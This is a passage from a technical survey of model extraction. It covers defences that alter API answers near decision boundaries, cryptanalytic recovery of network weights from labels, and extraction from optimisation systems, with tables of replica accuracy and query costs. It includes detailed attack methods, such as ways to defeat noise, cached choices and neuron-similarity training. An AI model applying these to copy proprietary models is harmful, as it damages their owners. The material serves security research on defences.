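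Suppose the limit is 1 and the first image with the top label "dog" scores 0.90 for dog, 0.10 for cat and 0 for fox. The API returns and stores these scores. The next image scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The differences add up to 0.60, so the API returns the first image's scores again. A third image scores 0.38, 0.30 and 0.32. It differs from the first by 1.04, so the API returns and stores its actual scores. The attacker can't tell the first two images apart from the scores returned, although the first is a clear dog and the second is much closer to the boundary. Repeating a query gives the same answer because the API always searches its stored scores in the same order.

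The table shows percentage accuracy on CUB200 for the Knockoff Nets attacks that Tang and colleagues tested. The strongest attack is the best of all those they tried, including the lookup table.

| Defence | Replica, answers at face value | Replica, D-DAE | Replica, strongest attack | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 82.2 |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9 | 60.9 | 71.2 | 82.2 |
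| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1 | 39.1 | 71.6 | 81.2 |
| Labels only | 49.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 82.2 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1 | 23.1 | 67.7 | 82.2 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0 | 45.5 | 55.6 | 82.2 |

D-DAE helped against prediction poisoning but made the replica worse against most of the other defences, so trying to recover the original scores doesn't always help the attacker. Only the two defences that discard information, ModelGuard-S and returning only labels, held up against the strongest attack. Of these, only ModelGuard-S gives users rough scores, which they may need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the best replica's accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.9% under every defence. Tang and colleagues conclude that no defence can do much there if it must always return the correct top label.

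ModelGuard-S hides how close an image is to the boundary but never changes its label, so an attacker can still find the boundary with a line search, exactly as against an undefended API. An owner could combine ModelGuard-S with the boundary layer, but users would then get some wrong labels.

### Retraining the model

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to make the model itself harder to copy. Xiao and colleagues train the target to have larger weights, because theory suggests that such networks take more examples to recover. They compared this with adaptive misinformation and with GRAD², another defence that alters scores to misdirect the replica's training. In the table, replica figures are the percentage of test images on which the replica agrees with the target, and user figures are the percentage the target classifies correctly.

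| Data set and defence | DFME replica | ActiveThief replica | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 58.6 | 78.1 | 89.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adaptive misinformation | 51.5 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GRAD² | 48.7 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger weights | 16.1 | 65.9 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.4 | 83.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive misinformation | 89.7 | 79.2 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, GRAD² | 87.1 | 81.2 | 89.1 |
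| CIFAR-10, larger weights | 79.5 | 83.4 | 88.4 |

Larger weights hindered the data-free attack most. On CIFAR-10, they barely affected the attack that used natural photos, yet users lost 1.8 points.

The attacker's training method mattered as much as the defence. Xiao and colleagues also built a method for strengthening existing attacks. It estimates some of the target's weights to give the replica a better start, makes the replica five times as wide, and then fine-tunes it on all the answers. Without a defence, it raised DFME's agreement with the target on Fashion-MNIST from 58.6% to 94.3% within the same query budget. Against adaptive misinformation, the strengthened attack still reached 88.6%, far above the ordinary attack's result without a defence. A low extraction rate may therefore reflect a poorly trained replica.

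In *A new model stealing defense based on DNN retraining*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) penalise the model during training for scores that change steeply around ordinary inputs, which moves the decision boundaries away from those inputs. They also add an extra class for samples close to a boundary, and the defence flips the labels of a small number of cases. They report that it outperforms leading methods.

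This design addresses one of the boundary layer's main drawbacks, because fewer users get altered answers if fewer real inputs lie close to the boundary. But an attacker who sends realistic photos also gets fewer altered answers, since those photos end up further from the boundary too. Moving the boundary should therefore work best against attackers who search for it or use artificial inputs.

Xiao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the boundary layer, expect it and similar defences to be less effective against data-free attacks, which can explore far more of the model's outputs than attacks using real photos can. They didn't test the layer, and their results for the two defences they did test are mixed. Both reduced agreement more for DFME than for ActiveThief on Fashion-MNIST, and so did GRAD² on CIFAR-10. The comparisons in *ModelGuard* and *QUEEN* also leave out the layer, so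 none of the three papers provides an independent check on the reductions of 1.5 to 4 points that Zheng and colleagues measured for image networks.

### What the attacker already has

A replica's accuracy may also depend more on the attacker's images than on the target's answers. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave attackers different shares of the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was 95.5%, an attacker with a tenth of the training images and no other queries reached 79.2%, and one with half of them reached 92.1%. On MNLI, a language task that involves classifying whether one sentence follows from another, attackers with the same shares reached 77.9% and 81.9%, compared with 83.6% for the target.

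The researchers then trained the same replicas on the target's full scores, on its labels alone and on the true labels from the data set. The replicas reached nearly the same accuracy in all three cases and learned at about the same speed. With suitable images, the attacker was using the target only as a source of labels. Adding unrelated or synthetic images helped attackers who had few suitable ones, but it added at most 1.4 points for attackers who had half of the training set.

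Random inputs are a poor substitute for real data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that only one random input in ten million resembles the CIFAR-10 data. They illustrate the problem with a straight boundary in two dimensions, where real inputs occur only around the middle section. An attacker can determine the line from any two points on it. If the defender bends the outer sections, an attacker who doesn't know which section matters has to learn the bends too, which takes at least six points for one bend on each side or ten for two. The bends don't affect users, who send no inputs near the outer sections.

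To test this on real networks, Shafran and colleagues built a hybrid model that gives plausible but wrong scores when the original model's confidence is low. Attackers who relied on unrelated images lost most of the benefit, and some did worse than if they had used only their few suitable images. The effect was weaker on MNLI, where the extra sentences resembled the real data. No defence of this kind affects an attacker whose inputs all look like users' inputs, and they argue that stopping such an attacker would require making the model less useful.

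They also question whether extraction saves money. Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Amazon's annotation service would cost $2,400. A data-free attack with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012, and at Amazon's old prediction price of $0.0001 it would save $400. The argument is weaker for attackers who already have suitable images, because at the same price the API would label all 60,000 for $6. Even if an image service charged ten times as much, the labels would cost only $60.

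A test of a defence should therefore include a replica that the attacker trains without the API, using the same images and labels from the next cheapest source. If that replica reaches 80%, a replica trained on undefended answers reaches 90%, and the defence lowers the second figure to 85%, then the defence has removed half of what the attacker gained from the API. If the replica trained without the API also reaches 90%, the attacker can ignore the defended answers, and the defence only raises the price the attacker pays for labels. The Caliber tests gave the attacker 25,000 images from the same collection as the target's, so they need this comparison more than the tests that used unrelated photos.

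## Recovering exact weights from precisely located boundary points

Many attackers would be satisfied with a replica that agrees with the target on 90% of images. Cryptographers have pursued a harder goal, recovering a neural network's actual weights from its answers. When the API returns only labels, their attacks rely entirely on points on the decision boundary, which they must locate to about twelve decimal places. Noise near the boundary should therefore disrupt these attacks more than others.

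### Why the boundary bends

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and adds a constant called the bias. In a ReLU network, the neuron outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. The places where neurons switch on or off divide the input space into cells, and the network's score is a different linear function of the input in each cell.

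The decision boundary is flat within a cell and usually bends where it enters the next one. Suppose a model with two features has the score

x₂ − 0.3 − 0.5 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.4).

When x₁ is below 0.4, the neuron is off and the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 0.3. Above 0.4, the neuron is on and the boundary rises with a slope of 0.5. An attacker can find a point where a hidden neuron switches by following the boundary to the bend, without seeing any scores.

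In a larger network with two features, a first-layer neuron switches along a straight line, and one bend gives one point on that line. A second bend caused by the same neuron determines the line, and the line's direction gives the ratio of the neuron's two weights. Nobody can recover more than the ratios, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias while halving the weights that later neurons apply to its output would leave the network's response to every query unchanged.

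### From scores to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attacked networks that return scores. Their attacker doesn't need the decision boundary, because the slope of the score changes wherever a neuron switches. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find a point where the slope changes.
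2. On each side of that point, the attacker measures how the score responds to each feature. For a first-layer neuron, the difference between the two sides is proportional to the neuron's weights.
3. The attacker works out on which side the neuron is on.
4. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs for any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

Recovering the weights of a network with 100,480 parameters took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. At Amazon's old price, the queries would cost $300. The copy's score never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

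The attack needs scores computed with 64-bit arithmetic, because errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. The attack therefore refines each layer before moving to the next. The attack's third step took exponential time in general, a problem that Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023).

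According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the researchers behind these early attacks regarded label-only access as a defence. The paper shows that labels can be enough to recover the weights. The attacker uses binary search to find a point on the boundary, changes one feature slightly, and searches for the change in another feature that leads back to the boundary. Repeating this for every feature gives the orientation of that flat piece of the boundary. The attacker collects many such pieces, guesses which neurons were on for each, and solves for the weights. The number of guesses grows so fast with network size that the largest networks tested had only four hidden neurons.

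*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) removed the guessing by using the bends. The attacker follows the boundary to a bend and measures the orientation of the flat pieces on both sides. The directions the two pieces share also lie in the surface where the neuron that causes the bend switches. They give all but one of that surface's directions, and a second bend from the same neuron supplies the last.

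To decide which side of the surface is the "on" side, the attacker measures how far the boundary continues on each side before it bends again. The distance tends to be shorter when the neuron is on, because its output helps switch neurons in later layers. A single measurement can be wrong, so the attacker takes a vote over many bends. If each measurement is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 are enough for 99% confidence.

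| Attack | Answers | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Scores | 100,480 | 128 | 3 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | 100,489 | 4 | 107 million |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Labels | 935,370 | 832 | no total given |

The last network classified CIFAR-10 images with 52% accuracy. The attack usually recovered its weights to at least 18 binary digits, but the researchers took shortcuts. They calculated the orientation of the flat pieces from the known weights instead of searching for it, skipped the step that groups bends by neuron, and assumed that all earlier layers had already been recovered exactly.

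A real attacker would have to pay for the searches. With 3,072 features, measuring an orientation takes 3,071 searches, and each bend needs two orientations. At 40 queries per search, each bend takes about 250,000 queries. The first layer needs a few thousand bends, so it would take about a billion queries and cost $100,000 at Amazon's old price. Later layers can need millions of bends, although an attacker who knows the earlier layers could measure each bend with fewer searches.

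More recent work has improved this attack and found limits to it. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow grouping step and reports extraction that is several orders of magnitude faster. Its tests include LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Ito, Miura and Todo found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, because the attacker needs to see it switch. These switches become exponentially harder to find as networks get deeper. The same researchers describe a complete label-only attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

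### How precise each boundary point has to be

Chen and colleagues located their boundary points to within 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶. They needed this precision because they calculated a slope from the ratio of two small distances. Small steps keep the search on one flat piece of the boundary but magnify errors. With a step of 0.00001, an error of 10⁻¹² in position becomes an error of about 10⁻⁷ in the slope, and solving for the weights magnifies it further.

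They measured this loss of precision on networks with two hidden neurons and 1,573 parameters, each trained to distinguish two handwritten digits. With boundary points accurate to 10⁻¹², the largest weight error ranged from 0.000004 to 0.0045, depending on the digits, which is 4 million to 4.5 billion times the error in the points. For the network that distinguished 2s from 3s, locating the points to within 10⁻¹⁴ reduced the largest error from 0.0045 to 0.00003, while the number of queries rose only from 1.13 million to 1.31 million.

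These attacks also assume that the API accepts arbitrary numbers as inputs. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels per colour, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest change is about 0.004. An API that accepts only such files would prevent the searches as published without altering the answers its users get.

### What noise does to the search

Both label-only attacks of 2024 assume that every label is correct, and neither paper tests its attack with noise. As published, the attacks would fail quickly. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, a search of 45 queries has less than a 1% chance of getting only correct labels.

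But an attacker can replace the binary search with one that tolerates errors and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. The table applies the earlier formulas for the number of queries to locating a single boundary point with 99% confidence. All the figures are new calculations and assume that the attacker can get separate noise for each answer. The soft margin and the straight-line noise are set as in the earlier examples.

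| Noise | Precision 10⁻³ | Precision 10⁻⁶ | Precision 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 40% of all labels flipped | 593 | 937 | 1,626 |
| Soft margin | 14,400 | 14 million | 14 trillion |
| Straight-line noise | 92,000 | 92 billion | 9 × 10²² |

Constant noise only makes the attack more expensive. Copying the digit networks takes about 25,000 searches, all of which must succeed. At a flip probability of 0.4, each search needs about 2,100 queries, which raises the cost from $113 to about $5,300.

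Noise that rises to one half at the boundary makes the published method impractical. With the soft margin, locating one boundary point to an accuracy of 10⁻¹² would cost $1.4 billion.

An attacker could work with less precise boundary points by taking wider steps. If a flat piece of the boundary is 0.1 wide, measuring its slope across the whole width means that a position error of 10⁻⁶ produces a slope error of only 10⁻⁵. Some evidence suggests that this kind of adaptation works. Noman and colleagues studied an API that rounds its scores, which hides the tiny differences that the 2020 attack relies on. Their adapted attack recovered the models by measuring slopes over longer intervals, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*.

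Rounding is much easier to get around than noise at the boundary. With the soft margin, locating a point to within 10⁻⁶ takes 14 million queries, and finding the orientation of one flat piece of the boundary in 784 features takes 783 such points. That would cost about $1.1 million. A slope error of 10⁻⁵ is already ten times the first-layer error that threatened recovery of the third layer in the 2020 attack.

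### The edge of the zone as a second boundary

The original boundary layer gives much weaker protection. It flips labels with the same probability throughout a sharply bounded zone, and its corner check puts an input in that zone if shifting one feature by Δ changes the label. An input on the zone's edge is therefore exactly one such shift away from the decision boundary. This means the edge consists of pieces of the boundary, each moved by Δ along one feature, and flat pieces keep their orientation when moved.

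The attacker can thus measure orientations on the edge of the zone without searching inside it. At ε = 0.01, 14 queries are enough to test whether an input lies in the zone, so locating a point on the edge to within 10⁻¹² takes about 560 queries. The same precision takes one-fourteenth as many without a defence. An attacker who knows Δ can then shift the edge back to find the biases.

The edge also has false bends where pieces shifted along different features meet. The attacker should be able to discard most of these when grouping the bends, since they won't fit any neuron consistently. This attack on the edge is newly derived and has not been tested experimentally. It needs separate noise for each answer. Near-duplicate queries can provide this even at this precision, because 64-bit inputs allow thousands of slightly different values within 10⁻¹² of any value near 1.

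### Training neurons to resemble one another

Kurian and Aysu proposed a defence in 2025 that leaves the API's answers alone. Their method, TraintoDefend, changes how the owner trains the network. It adds a penalty to the training objective,

λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, the sum runs over selected pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea was that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same place. An attacker who measured the change in slope there would get a mixture of their weights and couldn't separate them.

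The protection is in the weights, so the model needs no output noise and no extra computation to answer a query, but the penalty competes with accuracy during training. The owner can limit this by penalising fewer pairs or protecting only the first layer, which the attacker must recover first. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected models within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues call it the first dedicated defence against these attacks, although *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) had addressed the same kind of attack five years earlier.

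Wu and colleagues found that the defence works for a different reason than its designers thought. In six protected networks trained on handwritten digits, they made nearly 1.6 million small changes to inputs at which a neuron switches. No change of up to about 0.00003 switched two first-layer neurons at once, and only about 1% of changes of 0.001 did, so the attacker could still measure each neuron separately.

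The existing attack failed later, when it grouped the measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed, and with 784 features, ten were enough. Similar neurons easily pass that test even if their other 774 weights differ. One false match merges two whole groups, and in the four protected networks whose groups the researchers examined, the false matches involved every first-layer neuron.

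Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the weights and the bias together. The attack had recovered no first-layer neurons in any of the six networks. With the new rule it recovered all of them, with relative errors of at most 0.0000002. The attack used scores, and the test covered only the first layer. Still, the result shows that the 48 hours of resistance depended on an easily fixed flaw in the attacker's software.

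Giving neurons similar weights might be more useful when combined with noise. If the weights of two neurons differ by 0.1%, the attacker has to measure slopes more accurately than that to tell them apart, and noise near the boundary makes such accuracy harder to achieve. Wu and colleagues exclude output noise from their tests, so they don't show whether this would work. Making two neurons identical wouldn't help, because the attacker could then use one set of weights for both.

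### Exact weights and good copies

Noise that rises to one half at the boundary protects a model's exact weights far better than it protects its behaviour. Improving the precision of a boundary point from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹² takes four times as many queries without noise, but a billion times as many with the soft margin. An attacker who only wants a similar replica can stop at 10⁻³, or train on ordinary images and let the errors average out. Constant noise, even when confined to a sharply bounded zone, gives exact weights no comparable extra protection.

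How much this helps the owner depends on why the attacker wants the weights. For further attacks such as evasion, a good approximation may serve almost as well as an exact copy. In one test, Chen and colleagues compared two extractions of a network with 8,201 parameters. The less precise copy had errors of up to 0.07 in the score, but it gave the same label as the original on 99.98% of a million random inputs.

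## Altered decisions near a boundary in optimisation systems

Some services return a decision instead of a label. A delivery company's system might predict the cost of every road, solve an optimisation problem and show the customer only the best route. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) studies whether an attacker can copy the hidden prediction model from such decisions, and proposes a defence that alters a decision only when the predicted costs lie close to a boundary.

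The system takes a context x with d features, such as the time of day and the weather, and predicts n costs with a linear model, c = Px. It then solves a linear programme to find the decision w that minimises the total cost c·w subject to a set of linear constraints. The attacker knows the constraints and that the model is linear, but doesn't know the matrix P.

### How decisions divide up the predictions

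Suppose a system decides what share of two projects to fund. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and the two can add up to at most 1.5. The system predicts a profit for each project (a negative cost) and picks the shares with the highest total profit. Only five decisions can be optimal, apart from ties:

| Predicted profits | Share of project 1 | Share of project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0 | 0 |
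| Only project 1 positive | 1 | 0 |
| Only project 2 positive | 0 | 1 |
| Both positive, project 1 higher | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both positive, project 2 higher | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row describes a region in the space of predictions. Profits of 5 and 3 lead to the same decision as profits of 50 and 3, so an observer can infer little about the predicted profits from a single decision. The decision changes only at the boundaries, where one profit is zero or the two positive profits are equal.

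A classifier that returns only labels is a special case of an optimisation system. It picks the class that minimises the negative of the score, which is the class with the highest score. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, does the reverse and treats linear optimisation as a classification problem in which some mistakes are worse than others.

As with a classifier's labels, an attacker can't learn the overall scale of the predictions from decisions. Whether the attacker can recover everything else depends on the constraints. Without the limit of 1.5, the system would fund each project whenever its predicted profit was positive. Doubling every prediction for project 2 would then change no decision, so the attacker could never learn how the two projects' predicted profits compare. The limit forces the system to choose between the projects, which adds a boundary where their predicted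 profits are equal.

Elmachtoub and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Every constraint has a normal, a vector perpendicular to the surface where the constraint binds. The condition requires n linearly independent normals and another that is a linear combination of all n with nonzero coefficients. If it holds, any linear replica that makes the same decision as the target in every context equals the target up to scale.

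In the example, a replica that always makes the same decisions as the target must preserve the boundaries where one profit is zero, so its two profits can differ from the target's only by positive factors λ₁ and λ₂. It must also preserve the boundary where the profits are equal, so λ₁ = λ₂.

### Querying where the replica is undecided

The attack alternates between fitting a replica and choosing new queries:

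1. The attacker sends some contexts and records the decisions.
2. The attacker looks for a matrix that makes all the recorded decisions optimal. The misfit of a decision is the amount by which it costs more than the replica's own best decision, at the replica's predicted costs. Minimising the total misfit is itself a linear programme.
3. The attacker sends new contexts for which the replica's predictions lie exactly on a boundary or just beside one, and returns to step 2.
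4. The attack stops when every recorded decision is optimal for the replica to within a small tolerance.

Suppose the replica overestimates the profits of project 2 by 10%. If profits are positive, it chooses wrongly only when project 1 earns between 1 and 1.1 times as much as project 2, and few random contexts fall in that range. But where the replica predicts a tie, project 1 actually earns 10% more, so a query just beside that tie, on the side where the replica picks project 2, exposes the mistake. Liu recommends the same approach to honest analysts with a limited data-collection budget, because extra measurements help most where the remaining uncertainty could change the decision.

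Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the replica approaches the target, up to scale, as the tolerance shrinks and the queries move closer to the boundaries. The proof requires a perfect fit in every round and sufficiently varied queries. They also prove that the attack stops, but their bound on the number of rounds has the number of costs times the number of features in the exponent. With 5 costs and 10 features, the bound can easily exceed 10¹⁰⁰.

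On synthetic data, three rounds after the start were enough to bring the median error close to zero. The error is the angle between the target's predicted cost vector and the replica's. An attack that tried random cost directions did about as well with few features but clearly worse with 15 or 20. The linear attack also came within 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) of two nonlinear targets, a small neural network and a kernel regression, when the data behind them were linear.

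The full set of boundary queries covers every possible decision, and the number of decisions can grow exponentially with n. For larger problems, the researchers used random directions instead.

### One stored choice for each set of neighbours

The defence relies on the second-best decision being almost as good as the best near a boundary. Earlier researchers had used this idea to hide other kinds of information. In *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020) had an agent choose slightly worse actions to hide its private beliefs from an observer, and optimised the balance between secrecy and the quality of its actions.

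For each query, the defence of Elmachtoub and colleagues takes these steps:

1. It finds the best decision for the predicted costs.
2. It looks at the neighbouring decisions, whose regions share a wall with the region of the best one. It collects those whose regions lie within an angle ε of the predicted cost vector.
3. If there are none, it returns the best decision.
4. Otherwise it puts the best decision and the collected neighbours into one set. If this set has come up before, it returns the decision it stored then. If not, it picks a member of the set at random, stores the choice and returns it.

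This cache stores a choice for each set of candidate decisions, whereas the boundary layer's cache matches only exact inputs. Near-duplicate queries almost always lead to the same set and therefore the same answer.

The cost to users is the regret, the extra predicted cost of the returned decision compared with the best one. Its average is at most

L · ε · E‖c‖,

where L is the largest distance between any two possible decisions and E‖c‖ is the average length of the predicted cost vector. The bound follows from step 2. A neighbour that the defence returns would be optimal for some cost vector at most ε radians away, so at the predicted costs it can lose at most L · ε · ‖c‖.

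Suppose the predicted profits are 5.00 and 4.99, about 0.001 radians from a tie. With ε = 0.0015, the defence may return the decision that favours project 2. The predicted profit then falls from 7.495 to 7.490, a loss of 0.005, while the bound would allow a loss of 0.015.

As ε decreases, the average loss, or regret, usually shrinks faster than the bound. If predictions are spread evenly around the boundaries, halving ε halves both the share of altered decisions and the average loss per altered decision, so regret falls to about a quarter. For less even cases, Liu assumes that the share of contexts within a distance t of a boundary is at most K·t^s. If the cost vectors also have similar lengths, regret shrinks at least as fast as ε^(s+1).

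Utility counts every altered answer in full, while regret counts only how much worse the altered answer scores than the best one. Regret is a reasonable measure for delivery routes, because a route that costs 0.1% more than the best one is nearly as good. It can understate the harm of changing the label on a borderline medical scan, where the two labels may have almost equal scores but very different consequences.

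### What the attacker's error must be

Elmachtoub and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the attacker's error. Suppose the API returns an altered decision for some context, and the replica treats that decision as optimal. The replica's cost vector must then lie in a different region from the target's. The angle between the two vectors is at least ψ + φ, where ψ is the angle from the target's vector to the nearest neighbouring region and φ is the same angle for the replica's vector. Averaged over test contexts and over the random choices, the error is at least

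E[ψ(x) · (1 − 1/k(x))],

where k(x) is the number of candidate decisions. This bound never falls as ε grows.

The key assumption is that, for almost every test context, the attacker's replica treats the API's answer as optimal, whether or not the defence altered it. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave attackers who model the defence to future work. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses deliberately poor responses to hide a decision-maker's strategy, also leaves open what happens when the adversary knows about the masking.

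Even for attackers who meet the assumption, the theorem guarantees only a small error. If both projects are always profitable and the predictions are spread evenly over all such directions, a new calculation from the formula gives about 0.0000014 radians at ε = 0.0015. The real error can be several hundred times as large, because a linear replica with a misplaced boundary makes slightly wrong predictions nearly everywhere and the theorem counts only contexts near a boundary.

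### A boundary that moves instead of blurring

The following analysis does not appear in the paper. A system might recommend the cheaper of two routes, A and B, each with a predicted cost of around 10. At ε = 0.0015, the defence acts when the two costs differ by less than about 0.03, or 0.3%. The set of candidates is {A, B} on both sides of the tie, so one coin toss decides all such cases. If the coin picks A, the API recommends A unless B is more than 0.3% cheaper.

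An attacker therefore sees a sharp boundary in the wrong place, with no random errors. When the noise differs from input to input, an attacker can approach the true boundary by averaging many answers, which takes more queries. If the defence instead makes one choice for the whole zone, a line search needs no more queries than against an undefended API, but it converges to a point ε from the true boundary. An attacker who assumes the answers are correct can't reduce this error with more queries.

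Knowing ε doesn't remove the bias by itself. The attacker knows that the true boundary lies ε to one side of the apparent one, but not which side, and a wrong guess doubles the error. Several kinds of extra evidence could settle the question:

- **Reversed contexts.** Because the model is linear with no constant term, replacing x with −x reverses the sign of every predicted cost. An undefended API would always recommend different routes for x and −x. If it recommends A for both, both are in the zone. One line search with x and another with −x find the two edges of the zone, and the true boundary lies halfway between them. The attacker doesn't even need to know ε.
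- **A change of settings.** The owner starts a new cache when changing ε. If ε gets smaller while the model stays the same, the apparent boundary always moves towards the true one, and perhaps past it. The direction of the movement gives away the original coin toss.
- **Places where three regions meet.** The cache makes a separate choice for each combination of decisions, so the apparent boundary may jump from one edge of the zone to the other there, which shows the attacker both edges.

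An owner can block reversed contexts if real features, such as ages or distances, are never negative. The owner can also keep ε fixed until the next retraining. Hiding the places where regions meet is harder, but at ε = 0.0015 these places are tiny and the attacker has to search for them.

Moved boundaries also limit where the lower bound applies. In the funding example, the line where project 2 earns nothing has two halves, one where project 1 is profitable and one where it isn't. The defence shifts each half according to a separate coin toss, and a linear replica can reproduce both only if the shifted halves line up. The same is true of the line where project 1 earns nothing, so a linear replica can fit every altered answer in only a quarter of the possible outcomes. The averaged bound requires a fit in all of them, so it doesn't cover this example when profits can be negative. The attacker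 would also learn from the misfit that a defence is active.

Many attackers may not need the true boundary. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a learner who infers an objective from someone else's decisions, which may be suboptimal. After T decisions, the learner's total loss relative to the observed decisions grows no faster than

N ln T + √(D · N ln T),

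up to a constant factor, where N is the number of unknowns and D is the total suboptimality of the observed decisions. Their learner looks for one fixed set of costs, but the hidden matrix P fits the same framework if each of its n × d entries counts as an unknown. The defence keeps its average regret low, so D grows at most in proportion to T, and the learner's loss per decision shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the replica's decisions are on average at least as good as those the API gives its customers, even if its predicted costs are slightly wrong.

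### Tests on synthetic data and video recommendations

Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the defence on a problem like the funding example, with five items and ten features. The attackers sent 100 queries per round, up to a total of 3,000, which would cost $0.30 at Amazon's old price. One attack queried near the replica's boundaries, another used random directions, and a third divided its queries equally between the two. Without a defence, all three had a median error close to zero after 3,000 queries. At ε = 0.0015, the errors still fell with more queries, but after 3,000 all three were higher than without the defence. The mixed attack had the lowest error, or nearly the lowest, at every query budget shown. The reported errors are medians of only five runs, and none of the attackers modelled the defence.

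The researchers also compared the defence with adding Gaussian noise to the predicted costs, much as Caliber does to a classifier's scores. For the same regret, the stored choices raised the attacker's error more. This is probably because independent errors partly cancel when the attacker fits a model to many answers, whereas a stored choice pushes every answer near a boundary in the same direction. The comparison might change if attackers adapted to each defence. They could average out the Gaussian noise by repeating queries, and could use the evidence described above to correct some of the moved boundaries.

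With 20 items, checking every neighbour takes longer, so the researchers limited the defence to three neighbours per query. It still raised the attacker's error, but it also increased regret. The regret bound holds for this shortcut, but the lower bound on the attacker's error doesn't, because it requires the defence to consider all eligible neighbours.

The test on real data used KuaiRand-1K, a dataset published by Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) that contains 11.7 million interactions between 1,000 users and the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Elmachtoub and colleagues grouped the videos into five types and trained a linear model on 800 users to predict, from 18 features, how often a user clicks on each type. The system recommends up to three types. Since click rates are positive, the defence mainly changes the recommendation when the third- and fourth-ranked types have nearly equal predicted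 click rates. The researchers measured regret in predicted rather than actual clicks.

When the defence was weak, the attack that queried near boundaries had a lower error than one that chose all its contexts in advance. Strengthening the defence raised both errors, but the boundary-seeking attack's error rose more. Similarly, in the synthetic tests, the defence was more effective against the attack that stayed closest to the boundaries. An attacker who suspects such a defence could therefore choose contexts in advance or, like the mixed attack, send only half of the queries to the boundary.
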